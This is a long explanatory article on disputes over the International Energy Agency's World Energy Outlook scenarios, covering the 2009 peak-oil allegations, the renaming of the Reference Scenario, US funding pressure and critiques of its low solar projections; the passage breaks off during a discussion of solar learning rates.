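# Political disputes over the International Energy Agency's scenarios and their names

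## The International Energy Agency and its scenarios

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects energy data, coordinates its members' emergency oil stocks and publishes analysis of energy markets. Its flagship report, the World Energy Outlook (WEO), comes out each autumn and describes how the world's energy system could develop over the coming decades under several sets of assumptions, which the agency calls scenarios. Governments, oil producers and environmental groups have fought over which scenarios the WEO should include, what they should be called and which should come first. In 2025, under pressure from the United States, the agency brought back a scenario it had dropped in 2020. In 2026 the US energy secretary threatened to take the country out of the agency unless it dropped a different scenario. These disputes show what can happen to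 any set of scenarios, including scenarios of AI development, once governments and investors treat it as authoritative.

### Origins, members and money

The International Energy Agency (IEA) was created in response to an oil embargo. In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling crude to the United States because it supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War. The price rose from about $2.90 a barrel to $11.65 by the start of 1974, according to the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Restoring the International Energy Agency's Energy Security Mission* (2024), a report by the committee's Republican staff that mostly criticizes what the agency has since become. Hart, in *Will the International Energy Agency Keep Boosting Clean Energy?*, credits Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, with bringing the largest oil-consuming countries together to pool their data and prepare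 for the next shock. The IEA opened in November 1974 as an autonomous body within the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies. Some accounts list sixteen founding members and others, including the European Commission's *International Energy Agency*, list seventeen because they count Norway, which joined under a special agreement. France, the host country, did not join until 1992.

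A member has to belong to the OECD and keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports. The web page of the IEA's *Executive summary* (2026) for the latest WEO lists 32 members, six countries in the process of joining and fourteen "association" countries, including China and India. Only full members vote, so the United States has a say in the agency's work, but the big Gulf exporters, which are among its harshest critics, do not. The United States, an anxious importer in 1974, is now the world's largest producer of oil and gas, which gives its government a reason to care whether an official-looking projection shows demand for those fuels rising or falling.

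A governing board, made up of the energy minister or a senior official from each member country, has formal authority over the agency. According to the IEA's *Structure*, ministers meet every two years to set the agency's broad direction. Officials meet at least once a quarter, and their tasks include approving the two-year programme of work and the budget. The board also appoints an executive director, who runs the permanent staff, to a four-year term. Fatih Birol, previously the agency's chief economist, has held that post since September 2015 and won a third term in 2022. Decisions on managing the programme of work need a weighted majority, with a set number of votes for each country. Most other decisions, including the choice of executive director, need unanimity, though in practice the board prefers consensus for nearly everything. A government that dislikes a scenario therefore cannot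 count on a veto. It has to persuade the other members or the director, or use leverage outside the voting rules, such as its funding or membership.

The ministers have also changed the agency's purpose. In 2015 the board extended its work to energy security beyond oil, clean energy technology and closer ties with emerging economies. In 2022 the ministers adopted a "new guiding principle" of supporting countries in reaching net zero emissions from energy by mid-century. Critics in Washington tend to blame Birol for this, but staff of the U.S. Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, who are among those critics, acknowledge that the governing board voted for it.

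Press reports put the American share of the IEA's funding at either 14% or about a quarter. Both figures can be right, because they are shares of different totals. Members pay dues into a regular budget, which stood at €30.6 million in late 2024. The overall operating budget, which also includes voluntary contributions from governments and other donors, was €77.9 million for 2024, so well over half of the money was outside the regular budget. The Senate staff calculate that since 2021 the United States has provided on average 23% of the regular budget and 14% of the total. Waldman (2025), in *Republicans want IEA to stop predicting ‘peak oil’*, writes of about a quarter of the funding "from member countries", which matches the American share of the dues. Plumer (2026), in *U.S. Tells International Energy Agency to Drop Its Focus on Climate Change*, uses the 14% share of the total.

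The dollar amounts do not match either percentage very well. Wang and Holtmeier (2024) report that the United States was paying $5.8 million into the regular budget that year and had added voluntary sums of $1.1 million a year over the previous decade. At the exchange rate the Senate staff used, the $5.8 million is about 17% of the regular budget, and the two sums together are about 8% of the overall one. Averaging may explain part of the gap, because the 14% that Birol gave when he wrote to Republican lawmakers covers a whole decade, and the overall budget has grown quickly (it was €61.8 million in 2022). It is safest to treat both percentages as approximate. They also do not show whether the money was paid on time. *US two years behind on payments to energy club* (Mathiesen and Munster, 2026) reports, citing two officials, that the United States was two years late with its membership payments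 while it was threatening to leave.

### What a scenario is

A forecast states what its maker expects to happen, and the IEA makes many. For instance, the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026) forecasts that world electricity demand will grow by more than 3.5% a year on average over the rest of the decade. If growth averages 2% a year, the forecast will have been wrong.

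A scenario describes what would follow if governments, markets and technologies behaved in a stated way. If governments then behave differently, that does not refute the scenario, because its condition was not met. Critics can still fault a scenario if the modellers reasoned badly from the condition to the result, or if the condition was too unlikely to deserve attention. Scenarios are therefore hard to score, which makes it easy to argue about them, and the arguments tend to focus on the assumptions.

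The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that none of the WEO's scenarios is a forecast. All of them start from the same recent data and share the same assumptions about population and economic growth. They differ in their policies, their goal (if they have one) and how easily the world overcomes technological barriers. The Senate staff object that the fixed growth rate hides what a rapid move away from fossil fuels would cost. The IEA says it uses common assumptions so that readers can compare the effects of different energy choices.

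The agency also distinguishes between exploratory and normative scenarios. In an exploratory scenario, the modellers set the starting conditions and calculate what follows. The main example in WEO-2025 starts from the policies that governments have adopted or firmly put forward. Carbon Brief's *IEA* reported that this scenario leads to 2.5 °C of global warming in 2100, a figure the modellers did not set in advance. In a normative scenario, the modellers choose an outcome and work out how it could be reached. One that the agency introduced in 2025, called ACCESS for short, has everyone in the world getting electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040, and the modellers work out what would achieve this in each country.

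The IEA's main climate scenario is normative, so its goal can stay the same even as events diverge from the path it sets out. The scenario still reaches net zero emissions in 2050, but each year of delay adds to the emissions before then. In the 2024 edition, warming peaked just below 1.6 °C before falling. In the 2026 edition, it peaks at 1.7 °C and the overshoot lasts for decades, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*.

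Four scenarios have done most of the work in recent editions.

- In the Current Policies Scenario (CPS), the IEA counts only the policies that are already in law or in force. It also has new technologies spreading more slowly than they have in recent years, because of obstacles such as weak grids and scarce finance.
- In the Stated Policies Scenario (STEPS), the IEA also counts policies that governments have formally put forward but not yet adopted, where it judges that they are likely to carry them out. A climate pledge with no firm policy behind it does not automatically count.
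- In the Announced Pledges Scenario (APS), every government meets all its energy and climate targets in full and on time, whether or not it has passed the laws to do so. The IEA left the APS out of WEO-2025, explaining that many countries had yet to submit the new pledges due that year.
- In the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario (NZE), the world's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions fall to net zero in 2050. It dates from 2021, when the presidency of the COP26 climate conference asked the IEA what limiting warming to 1.5 °C would mean for energy.

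The NZE is normative, and the IEA has classed the other three scenarios as exploratory. These three reflect progressively less firm government commitments, from laws in the CPS to plans in the STEPS and pledges in the APS. Each has its own policy-inclusion rule, which sets which laws, plans and pledges count. The choice of rule largely determines how much oil, gas and coal the world burns in the scenario, although the CPS and STEPS also differ in how fast technology spreads. The APS fits the exploratory label a little awkwardly because its starting conditions are themselves goals.

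### Which scenarios appeared when

The agency published the first WEO in 1977 and has published the report annually since 1998. It has changed the scenarios so often that readers need a key to compare editions. The table lists only the main scenarios.

| Edition | Exploratory | Normative |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A business-as-usual projection, with no new climate policies | – |
| 2000–2009 | Reference Scenario, which at first took in the climate policies already in place in OECD countries | Climate scenarios in some editions |
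| 2010–2016 | CPS (the Reference Scenario under a new name) and New Policies Scenario | 450 Scenario |
| 2017–2018 | CPS and New Policies Scenario | Sustainable Development Scenario (SDS) |
| 2019 | CPS and STEPS (the New Policies Scenario under a new name) | SDS |
| 2020 | STEPS | SDS |
| 2021–2024 | STEPS and APS | NZE |
| 2025 | CPS and STEPS | NZE and ACCESS |
| 2026 | CPS and STEPS | NZE |

The NZE replaced the agency's earlier climate scenarios, the 450 Scenario and the SDS. In the newest edition, the main scenarios hardly changed after the 2026 oil and gas crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, so the agency added a separate "case", in which countries respond more strongly to the shock and oil and gas decline faster. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, counts five possible energy futures in that edition and finds only incremental reductions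 in fossil fuel demand in four of them.

### Who uses the Outlook

According to Axios' *IEA takes heat as GOP alleges shift from energy security* (2024), policymakers, academics, journalists and civil society groups constantly cite the agency's work. Plumer adds that energy companies and investors often cite it as a basis for long-term planning. General statements like these are easier to find than specific decisions that a scenario visibly influenced.

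The clearest case comes from the United States, where the Biden administration paused approvals of new liquefied natural gas (LNG) exports early in 2024. To justify the pause, it cited IEA projections from STEPS in which world demand for gas peaks before 2030. The US government's own Energy Information Administration had projections in which demand for gas keeps growing to 2050, and the Senate staff accuse the administration of ignoring them. The staff also write that the pause rested "entirely" on the IEA, but the news accounts support a weaker claim. Waldman reports that the administration referred to the IEA's figures, and Wang and Holtmeier write that it relied on them. Even on the weaker claim, officials used the result of one conditional exercise as a reason to delay real projects.

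There is less evidence about how companies use the scenarios. Waldman writes that the agency's findings can make it easier or harder for an energy project to get finance or a permit. This is plausible, but the LNG pause is the only case in the article. Mark Mills, who runs the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank hostile to the agency's recent scenarios, went further and told Waldman that people had used them to discourage or cancel investment in oil. The Spanish utility Iberdrola uses the scenarios more modestly. Its *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025* charts the growth in electricity demand to 2035 under the CPS and STEPS side by side, citing the IEA as the source. The chart labels the two scenarios separately, a distinction many readers don't make. A company that sells electricity has an obvious interest in displaying such a chart, and the chart doesn't show how Iberdrola plans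 its own investments.

The IEA names the US Department of Energy in the acknowledgements of WEO-2025, along with ministries from Japan, Germany, Britain and other member countries. These states help to produce the report, pay for it and then quote it.

### Why the default carries weight

Readers treat the scenarios as forecasts regardless of what the agency tells them. The trade magazine New Energy World wrote of WEO-2025 that the IEA "predicts" the world will probably overshoot 1.5 °C. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025* says the agency predicts a 40% rise in peak electricity demand, and describes the exploratory scenarios as "business-as-usual", a label the IEA had called potentially misleading before WEO-2025 came out. Neither publication has a stake in the dispute over fossil fuels. The agency's opponents do the same. The National Center for Energy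 Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* treats the scenarios as the basis of "IEA forecasts" and welcomes the CPS as "a more realistic baseline".

Some of this is carelessness, but there is also a practical reason. An official deciding on an export terminal, or a bank considering a twenty-year loan, usually needs a single demand curve. The WEO offers several without assigning them probabilities, and few readers have their own energy model to help them choose. The natural choice is the scenario that looks like the agency's main one. It is also the easiest to defend afterwards, since whoever relied on it can say they used the IEA's number. A scenario that readers use as the yardstick for the others, and as the future to expect if nothing special happens, is in practice a reference scenario, even without that title, which the IEA retired in 2010.

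The agency has not done much to discourage people from reading its scenarios as forecasts. In its abstract, the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) calls the series "the most authoritative source of global energy analysis and projections". The Senate staff observe that "forecast" and "projection" are both synonyms for "outlook", and they have a point. STEPS makes it even harder to distinguish a scenario from a forecast. The IEA includes a planned policy in that scenario only if it thinks governments are likely to carry it out, and forecasts consist of such judgements about what will happen. People can hardly be blamed for taking the result as a prediction.

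In AFP's *IEA feels the heat as Washington pushes pro-oil agenda* (2025), published shortly before the 2025 edition, Marc-Antoine Eyl-Mazzega, an energy specialist at the French Institute of International Relations, says the big question is how people interpret the scenarios, because for some they serve as a reference, "even dogma". Carbon Brief reported that the edition put the CPS in chapter three and first in the data tables, ahead of STEPS in chapter four.

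## The 2009 oil dispute and the renaming of the reference scenario

In 2009 the IEA still called one of the WEO's scenarios the Reference Scenario. *New energy realities* (2008), the agency's press release for the 2008 edition, describes it as a scenario in which governments adopt no new policies and world energy demand grows by 1.6% a year to 2030. To meet that demand, oil supply would have to rise from about 84 mb/d in 2007 to 106 mb/d in 2030. Believers in "peak oil", the idea that world oil production was at or near its maximum and would soon fall, thought this was impossible, and in November 2009 they got support from inside the agency.

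### What the insider alleged

On Monday 9 November, the day before the IEA published WEO-2009, the British newspaper The Guardian published a story online in which a senior IEA official accused the agency of deliberately hiding a coming oil shortage (reprinted by Our World as *Oil Reserve Estimates Inflated?*). The official, who would not give his name for fear of reprisals, said the United States had encouraged the agency to understate how fast output from existing fields was declining and to overstate the chances of finding new oil. His explanation was that people at the agency feared lower figures would set off a panic on the financial markets, and that the Americans feared losing their power over access to oil. He said many of his colleagues thought the world could not sustain output of even 90 to 95 mb/d.

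The Guardian quoted a second anonymous senior source, who had left the agency. He described a rule at the IEA that it was "imperative not to anger the Americans", and said the world had already entered the peak oil zone.

The story offers little evidence for a serious charge. It contains no document or field data, and it describes no occasion on which an American official asked for a number to change. Outsiders could check only the official's account of the agency's projections for 2030, which he said had fallen from 120 mb/d in 2005 to 116 and then to 105. He was roughly right, though Mother Jones (2009) gives 115 mb/d for 2005 and 106 for 2008, so the 120 figure belongs to an earlier edition. But the falling projections show only that the agency had come to think its earlier numbers were too high, not why they were high. An agency that wanted to hide a shortage would have had little reason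 to cut its figure by more than a tenth in a few years.

John Hemming, the MP who chaired the British parliamentary group on peak oil and gas, told the Guardian that IEA officials had also contacted him, unhappy that the agency was not sceptical enough about its predictions. His account makes it more likely that some staff disagreed with the published figures, but it provides no further evidence of American pressure.

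The story still did damage, partly because the British government, according to the Guardian, always used the IEA's statistics rather than its own to argue that long-term oil supplies faced little threat. Resilience's *Peak oil review* (2009) judged that the story had overshadowed WEO-2009 and may have brought peak oil more media attention than ever before.

### How the IEA replied

An IEA spokesman told the Guardian that peak oil critics had often wrongly questioned the agency's figures, and declined to say more until the new edition was out. That edition repeated the projection of 105 mb/d in 2030. Richard Jones, the deputy executive director, then told CNN that the agency was itself warning that oil and gas were running out, though more slowly than some peak oil theorists believed. He added that the oil industry generally thought the IEA too pessimistic (Whiteman 2009, *Energy agency rejects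 whistleblower allegations of oil cover up*).

The IEA gave a fuller answer by email to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency. *IEA refutes criticism* (Badalova, 2009) quotes an IEA representative calling the allegations groundless and "logically inconsistent". The representative wrote that the agency had warned for years that the world needed more investment to make up for declining output from ageing fields. Decline rates could rise from 6.7% a year to 8.6% by 2030, and even if demand stayed flat, producers would need 45 mb/d of new capacity just to maintain output.

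This is a good reply on the decline of existing fields. Fatih Birol, then the IEA's chief economist, had given the same figure of 45 mb/d at a meeting at Columbia University in February 2009, nine months before the story, and compared it to four times the capacity of Saudi Arabia. An agency trying to play down decline would be unlikely to publicize it like that. On American pressure, the IEA said only that its analysis was independent and neutral, and neither side produced evidence that would let an outsider settle that part of the dispute.

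### The Uppsala reassessment

On the same day as the Guardian's story, the journal *Energy Policy* accepted *The Peak of the Oil Age* (Aleklett, Höök and colleagues, 2009), which criticized the oil projection in WEO-2008's Reference Scenario on technical grounds. Most of the researchers worked at Uppsala University in Sweden, and they were not neutral. Kjell Aleklett had co-written a 2003 article that Resilience's *Comments on Guardian article* (2009) describes as the first peer-reviewed paper on peak oil. But they published their method and numbers, so readers could check their work, which was not possible with the insider's claims.

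The Uppsala group began with the IEA's chart of future production and converted it into numbers with a program that reads values off an image. The IEA had divided supply into six parts: fields already producing, known fields not yet developed, fields not yet found, extra oil from better recovery techniques, non-conventional oil such as Canadian oil sands, and natural gas liquids (propane, butane and similar products that come up with natural gas). For each part, the group asked whether the IEA's projected output was plausible.

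Their main tool was the depletion rate of remaining recoverable resources, which measures how fast producers are draining what is left:

depletion rate = production in a year ÷ (total recoverable oil − oil already produced)

For example, Aleklett and colleagues estimated the North Sea's total recoverable oil at about 75 billion barrels. At its peak in 2000, the North Sea produced 6.4 million barrels a day, or about 2.3 billion a year. The depletion rate was 5.6%, which implies that about 42 billion barrels were left. Companies had developed the North Sea unusually fast. The depletion rate in Britain's part reached 6.9%, compared with 2.6% for the United States and 2.4% for Russia at their peaks. The group took 7% as a practical upper limit for a region and asked what rates the IEA's projection implied.

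The projected depletion rates turned out to be far higher. Known but undeveloped fields were projected to produce 22.5 mb/d in 2030, or about 8.2 billion barrels a year, when only about 72 billion barrels would remain. That is a rate of roughly 11% a year across 1,874 fields around the world. The rate for fields not yet found is about 10%. The Uppsala group replaced these rates with ones closer to past experience. It let offshore fields outside OPEC, the oil exporters' group, develop as fast as the North Sea had. It limited onshore fields outside OPEC, mostly Russian, to about 3%, and OPEC's own fields to between 2% and 2.5%, because OPEC countries have usually preferred to make their oil last.

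| Source of oil in 2030 (mb/d) | IEA, WEO-2008 | Uppsala |
|---|---|---|
| Fields already producing | 27.1 | 27.1 |
| Known fields not yet developed | 22.5 | 13.6 |
| Fields not yet found | 19.2 | 8.7 |
| Better recovery techniques | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Non-conventional oil | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Natural gas liquids, in oil equivalent | 14.9 | 11.5 |
| Processing gains | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| World supply | 101.5 | 75.8 |

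The Uppsala column adds up to 76.4, slightly more than the group's printed total. The IEA's total here is lower than its published 106.4 mb/d because the group converted natural gas liquids, which contain less energy per barrel, into their equivalent in oil. The Uppsala figure would be close to 80 mb/d without this conversion.

About three-quarters of the gap comes from the two kinds of field that had not yet started producing. The rest comes from slower growth in the oil sands and an inconsistency in how the IEA treated natural gas liquids. The agency had stated that each unit of gas would keep yielding the same amount of liquids, yet it projected a 90% rise in liquids output and only a 47% rise in gas output. This is the group's strongest criticism because it does not depend on any judgment about geology.

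The Uppsala group rejected the IEA's total because they disagreed about how quickly companies could extract the oil, but they accepted both of the inputs that the insider had called distorted. The insider had said that the IEA was understating the decline of existing fields. Aleklett and colleagues, who had studied decline rates themselves, found "nothing to object to" in the projection for those fields, though they complained that the IEA had said too little about decline rates getting worse. The insider had also said that the agency was exaggerating future discoveries. The IEA's projection relied on finding 114 billion barrels, and the group's own extrapolation gave 121 billion.

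Their case therefore depended on the 7% limit. They acknowledged that this was only the highest rate anyone had observed, and that producers might exceed it with enough investment and high enough prices. A second weakness is easier to see now than it was in 2009. The method estimates how fast oil can flow from each source on the IEA's list, so it misses any source the IEA left out.

### What oil production has done since

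The Uppsala group concluded that world oil production had very probably passed its peak. The group also ran a case in which new fields started up much faster, but the peak came only a few years later. In every case, production in 2030 was lower than in 2009.

Production rose instead. According to 崔's Chinese-language news report *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (2026), the IEA expects world supply to fall by 4.8 mb/d in 2026 and then rise by 6.6 mb/d to 108.1 mb/d in 2027. Those figures imply average supply of about 106.3 mb/d in 2025 and 101.5 mb/d in 2026. The fall in 2026 came from the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, which cut exports from the Gulf. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reported that supply was back to 105.4 mb/d by October. Even with the war, producers pumped over 20 mb/d more in 2026 than the Uppsala group thought possible for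 2030, and more than the insider's colleagues thought the world could sustain.

On total supply, the IEA was much closer. Production in 2025 almost matched the 106.4 mb/d that the agency had projected for 2030. The comparison slightly overstates the match, because the IEA's monthly figures include biofuels, which the 2008 projection left out. Without biofuels, the 2025 figure would be a few million barrels a day lower, but still far nearer to the IEA's projection than to 80 mb/d.

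The IEA was less accurate about where the oil would come from. Much of the growth since 2009 came from American shale, which companies learned to exploit cheaply by hydraulic fracturing. Neither column of the table lists shale separately. The agency also soon lowered its projection for ordinary crude. WEO-2008 projected that crude output would reach 75 mb/d in 2030. Two years later, the main scenario in *World Energy Outlook 2010* had output levelling off at 68 to 69 mb/d by 2020 and never regaining its 2006 peak of 70 mb/d. Part of that cut reflects weaker demand in the new main scenario, but it brought the agency close to the Uppsala group's view that crude had peaked. The agency's projection was still far above the 55 mb/d to which the group expected output to fall.

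The production record removes the main reason people had for believing the insider's charge about the IEA's motive, which was that the projected numbers looked impossible. It does not disprove the charge, because someone could have inflated the 2008 projection under pressure and shale output could then have raised production to match it.

### Why the IEA retired the Reference Scenario

The IEA released its next WEO on 9 November 2010, according to IISD (2010), a research institute on sustainable development. This was exactly a year after the Guardian's story. In the foreword, executive director Nobuo Tanaka wrote, "The old Reference Scenario is dead (though reborn as the Current Policies Scenario)." A New Policies Scenario became the central one. In the third, the 450 Scenario, governments limit the concentration of greenhouse gases to about 450 parts per million, which gives a reasonable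 chance of keeping warming to 2 °C.

The agency attributed the change to developments in government policy and did not connect it to the previous year's dispute over oil. In September 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies committed to phasing out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. In December governments reached the Copenhagen Accord, a non-binding climate agreement that nearly 140 countries had associated themselves with by mid-2010. A main scenario that assumed these commitments would have no effect looked increasingly artificial. The IEA wrote that government policy was arguably the largest uncertainty in energy up to 2035, and that most governments would act, although nobody could tell how, when or how vigorously.

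The modellers' solution was to treat countries' pledges cautiously. Where a country had pledged a range, they used the weaker end, so they assumed China would cut the carbon intensity of its economy by 40% from its 2005 level instead of 45%. Where climate policy was very uncertain, they assumed the country would miss its target. The IEA accepted that readers might find these assumptions contentious and said it was not judging the countries concerned.

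Tanaka wrote in the foreword that predicting governments was "a hazardous business", and that the agency had only taken them at their word without trying to guess at further commitments. But the first chapter shows that the modellers had to make some guesses, because most pledges ran only to 2020 and the projections ran to 2035. They assumed that every OECD country would adopt an economy-wide emissions target and join a harmonised carbon market covering power and industry, with a carbon price of $50 a tonne in 2035. They also assumed international agreements covering industries such as cement and cars. These guesses were modest, and some guess was unavoidable, since freezing policy in 2020 would also have been an assumption about what governments would do, and probably a worse one.

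The IEA told readers not to treat either scenario as a forecast, but its warning about the Current Policies Scenario was stronger. It said that scenario should "in no sense" count as a forecast, because energy and climate policies were certain to change in many countries, if not most. About the New Policies Scenario it said only that actual policies might turn out quite different, while describing firm action by many governments as likely. This wording suggested that the New Policies Scenario was the more probable of the two. The IEA also said it was deliberately giving that scenario more attention, to show where current plans would lead if governments carried them out cautiously.

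### What the change did to the headline

WEO-2010 can be used to measure the effect of the switch because the IEA assumed the same population and the same economic growth in all three scenarios. The energy-use percentages below come from its figures for 2008 and 2035.

| WEO-2010 | Current Policies | New Policies | 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All energy, change 2008–2035 | +47% | +36% | +22% |
| Coal | +59% | +19% | −25% |
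| Oil | +24% | +15% | −6% |
| Natural gas | +56% | +44% | +15% |
| Fossil fuels' share in 2035 | 79% | 74% | 62% |
| Oil price in 2035, in 2009 dollars a barrel | 135 | 113 | 90 |

The headline figure was 36%, which appears in the first highlight of the chapter on energy projections and again in the agency's slides on the edition (IEA, 2010). Under the old practice, the headline would have been 47%, from the same model and data. The choice of scenario mattered even more for coal, because the projected increase to 2035 was three times as large in the scenario that the agency had just stopped treating as central.

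Energy demand grew clearly more slowly in the new edition's main scenario than in the previous year's, mostly because the IEA had chosen to put a different scenario first. When the agency compared its Current Policies Scenario with the previous year's Reference Scenario, it found that total energy demand in 2030 differed by less than 1%. New policies since 2009 had pushed demand down, and a faster recovery from the financial crisis had pushed it back up.

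The switch also changed what peak oil meant in the WEO. In the New Policies Scenario, oil production came close to a peak by 2035 without reaching one. In the 450 Scenario, it peaked at 86 mb/d just before 2020 because governments acted to use oil more efficiently and develop alternatives. The IEA stressed that the cause would not be a shortage of oil in the ground. Critics had accused the agency in 2009 of hiding a limit on supply, but from 2010 a peak in the WEO was mainly a result of climate policy, so anyone who disliked the projection had reason to look at which policies the modellers had counted.

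The New Policies Scenario, which the IEA promoted, has so far matched actual oil demand less closely than the scenario the IEA demoted. It had the world using 99 mb/d of oil and 4.4 mb/d of biofuels in 2035. The demand figures in the report by 崔 imply that the world used about 105 mb/d in 2025, biofuels included, so demand passed the scenario's 2035 level ten years early. Oil was also far cheaper in 2025 than the $105 a barrel, in 2009 dollars, that the modellers had assumed, and cheap oil encourages people to use more of it, so the higher demand doesn't show that governments broke their promises. It does mean that adding likely policies to a scenario won't necessarily bring it closer to what happens.

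### From New Policies to Stated Policies

The New Policies Scenario kept its name and remained the IEA's central scenario for nine years. In WEO-2019 the IEA renamed it the Stated Policies Scenario. The agency said the new name was meant to underline that the scenario counted only specific policies that governments had already announced. It wanted the scenario to reflect governments' plans without guessing how those plans might change.

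The old name, "New Policies", could be misread as referring to policies that nobody had yet proposed, and the 2010 scenario did include some in its carbon markets after 2020. The word "Stated" makes governments responsible for the result, since they stated the policies themselves, but it leaves the agency's own role less clear. The agency still had to decide which statements to believe and how far governments would carry them out, and the name does not show those decisions, which some critics disputed.

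Unlike the 2010 change, this one did not alter the order of the scenarios. Stated Policies remained the central scenario, and the Current Policies Scenario remained the baseline until the IEA dropped it the following year.

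## The dispute over low solar projections

Peak oil critics thought the IEA expected too much oil, while environmental groups and solar researchers complained that it kept projecting too little solar power. Each year, they said, the IEA updated its starting point to match existing panels, then projected that yearly installations would stay roughly the same. Instead, installations kept growing. The complaint covers editions going back to 2002, and people still make it. Hannam (2026), in *"Reality keeps surprising the IEA" when it comes to global solar growth*, describes a new book on the agency's record.

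The dispute is mostly about additions, the solar capacity installed each year. Capacity is the maximum output of all the panels in place, in gigawatts (GW) or terawatts (TW, a thousand gigawatts). If additions stay flat, capacity still rises by the same amount each year. The IEA could therefore describe a bright future for solar power while projecting that the solar panel industry would stop growing. pv magazine's *IEA sells solar short* (2018) complained that the agency's glowing words did not match its scenarios.

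### Hoekstra's chart

The best-known version of the complaint is a chart by Auke Hoekstra, an adviser on electric mobility at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. Hoekstra tweeted it in mid-May 2017 and updated it that November, when WEO-2017 came out, according to Green Car Reports (2017). It plots gigawatts added per year. A thick black line shows actual installations worldwide, and a separate line for each WEO edition shows the IEA's projection from that point. Hoekstra had WEO data for 13 of the previous 16 years, 24/7 Wall St. (2017) reported. The black line keeps getting steeper, while the IEA's lines branch off from it almost level.

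Hoekstra concluded that every edition since 2002 had assumed the solar sector "would hardly grow or even contract". The next edition, WEO-2018, followed the same pattern, with yearly solar additions in its central scenario declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*.

A dozen flat projections in a row, each starting higher than the last, suggest that the modellers kept updating the data without changing whatever made the line flat, though a single flat projection could be a sensible guess about a young industry that depends on subsidies. Koomey made this point in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, where he called the chart iconic and puzzling. The chart uses the New Policies Scenario, which deliberately left out policies that governments had not yet put forward, so the low figures could come from that omission or from bad modelling.

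### The Energy Watch Group study

In September 2015, two years before the chart, Metayer, Breyer and Fell published a more systematic comparison for the Energy Watch Group, which describes itself as an international network of scientists and parliamentarians (Energy Watch Group, 2015). Hans-Josef Fell was the group's president, and Christian Breyer was professor of solar economy at Lappeenranta University of Technology in Finland, which took part in the study. Both were campaigning for renewable energy, but anyone with old copies of the WEO could repeat their comparison.

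The Energy Watch Group compared the solar and wind projections that the IEA published between 1994 and 2014 with the capacity later installed, and judged the projections "misleading". Its most quoted example, given in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, comes from WEO-2010, which projected that solar capacity would reach 180 GW in 2024. The world reached that capacity in January 2015, a little over four years after that edition came out.

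*Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026), from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme linked to the agency, puts world solar capacity at 2,960 GW at the end of 2025, including about 690 GW added that year. Capacity at the end of 2024 was therefore about 2,270 GW, or 12.6 times the projection for that year.

The group returned to the subject that November, when WEO-2015 came out. Breyer (2015), in *Why does the IEA keep underestimating solar and wind?*, pointed out that solar additions in the New Policies Scenario averaged about 34 GW a year, when the industry expected to install at least 50 GW in 2015 alone. Wind additions averaged 40 GW a year, against about 51 GW in the latest full year. The group also said that the industry had already reached the solar investment costs that the IEA assumed for 2025 to 2040, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious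 errors" says NGO* (2015). This criticism is more damaging because the rules about which policies to count don't require a modeller to use old prices.

### The IEA's defence

The IEA told the German broadcaster DW that such criticism rests on "a common misconception about the purpose of the Outlook". Its defence is that the central scenario only shows where existing and planned policies lead, so a wrong number in it is not a failed prediction. In the foreword to WEO-2015, the IEA went further, writing that success lay in stimulating change, not in matching its own projections. It invited the negotiators at that year's Paris climate conference "to destroy our projections in our central scenario".

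The defence has more merit than the critics tended to allow. If a government subsidizes solar power through a fixed budget or quota, and never renews or enlarges it, one would expect roughly flat additions. The defence can also explain why the projections were always too low. As long as governments keep adding support for renewables, a scenario that excludes future policies will keep coming out low, however good the model is. So the repeated low projections in Hoekstra's chart don't prove that the modelling was bad.

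But holding policy fixed only protects the IEA from complaints about policy. The modellers still had to estimate how much solar power people would buy under those policies, and they could have got that wrong. One way to check is to see how much more solar power their model projected under stronger policies.

Koomey made this comparison for WEO-2017 and WEO-2018, with a colleague who plotted solar additions in all three main scenarios. Going from the Current Policies Scenario to the New Policies Scenario almost doubled yearly additions by 2040 in the 2017 edition and raised them by about half in the 2018 edition. Going on to the Sustainable Development Scenario, the agency's climate scenario at the time, roughly doubled them again in both. (Koomey describes the New Policies Scenario as one where governments renew policies that would otherwise expire, which isn't quite the IEA's definition,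 but the plotted numbers are the agency's own.)

### Separating policy from cost

These ratios make it possible to divide up the error in a single projection. WEO-2015 is a good edition to use because Breyer gives the average for its central scenario. The world started 2015 with about 180 GW of solar capacity. At 34 GW a year for eleven years, the total at the end of 2025 would be

180 + (11 × 34) = 554 GW.

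The actual figure was about 2,960 GW, which is 5.3 times as much. The shortfall is about 2,400 GW.

Now suppose that governments had adopted the much stronger policies of the agency's climate scenario, and had done so at once. Following Koomey's comparison, additions double to 68 GW a year:

180 + (11 × 68) = 928 GW.

Stronger policy therefore accounts for 374 GW of the shortfall, or about 16%. The other 84% must have other causes, chiefly the modellers' assumptions about costs and how fast people would install panels. The estimate is rough because it assumes even additions from year to year and uses a ratio from later editions. But it favours the IEA, because it doubles additions from the first year, while in the model they did not double until 2040. Even if additions had quadrupled, which is roughly the full difference between the weakest and strongest policies in WEO-2017, capacity would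 have reached only 1,676 GW.

A harder objection is that policy and cost can't be cleanly separated. De l'Epine (2026), who manages market analysis for the solar research programme, writes that an industry push from China continues to drive the world market. Someone who counts China's support for its panel makers as policy could attribute a good part of the 84% to policy instead. That would help the IEA less than it seems, because its model did not come near the real figure even under the strongest policies the agency was then testing. The split is therefore best read as a finding about the model.

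Koomey suggests where the trouble lay. The cost of a mass-produced product tends to fall by a steady percentage, called the learning rate, each time total production doubles. For solar panels the rate has been 20–25%. After *n* doublings,

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ.

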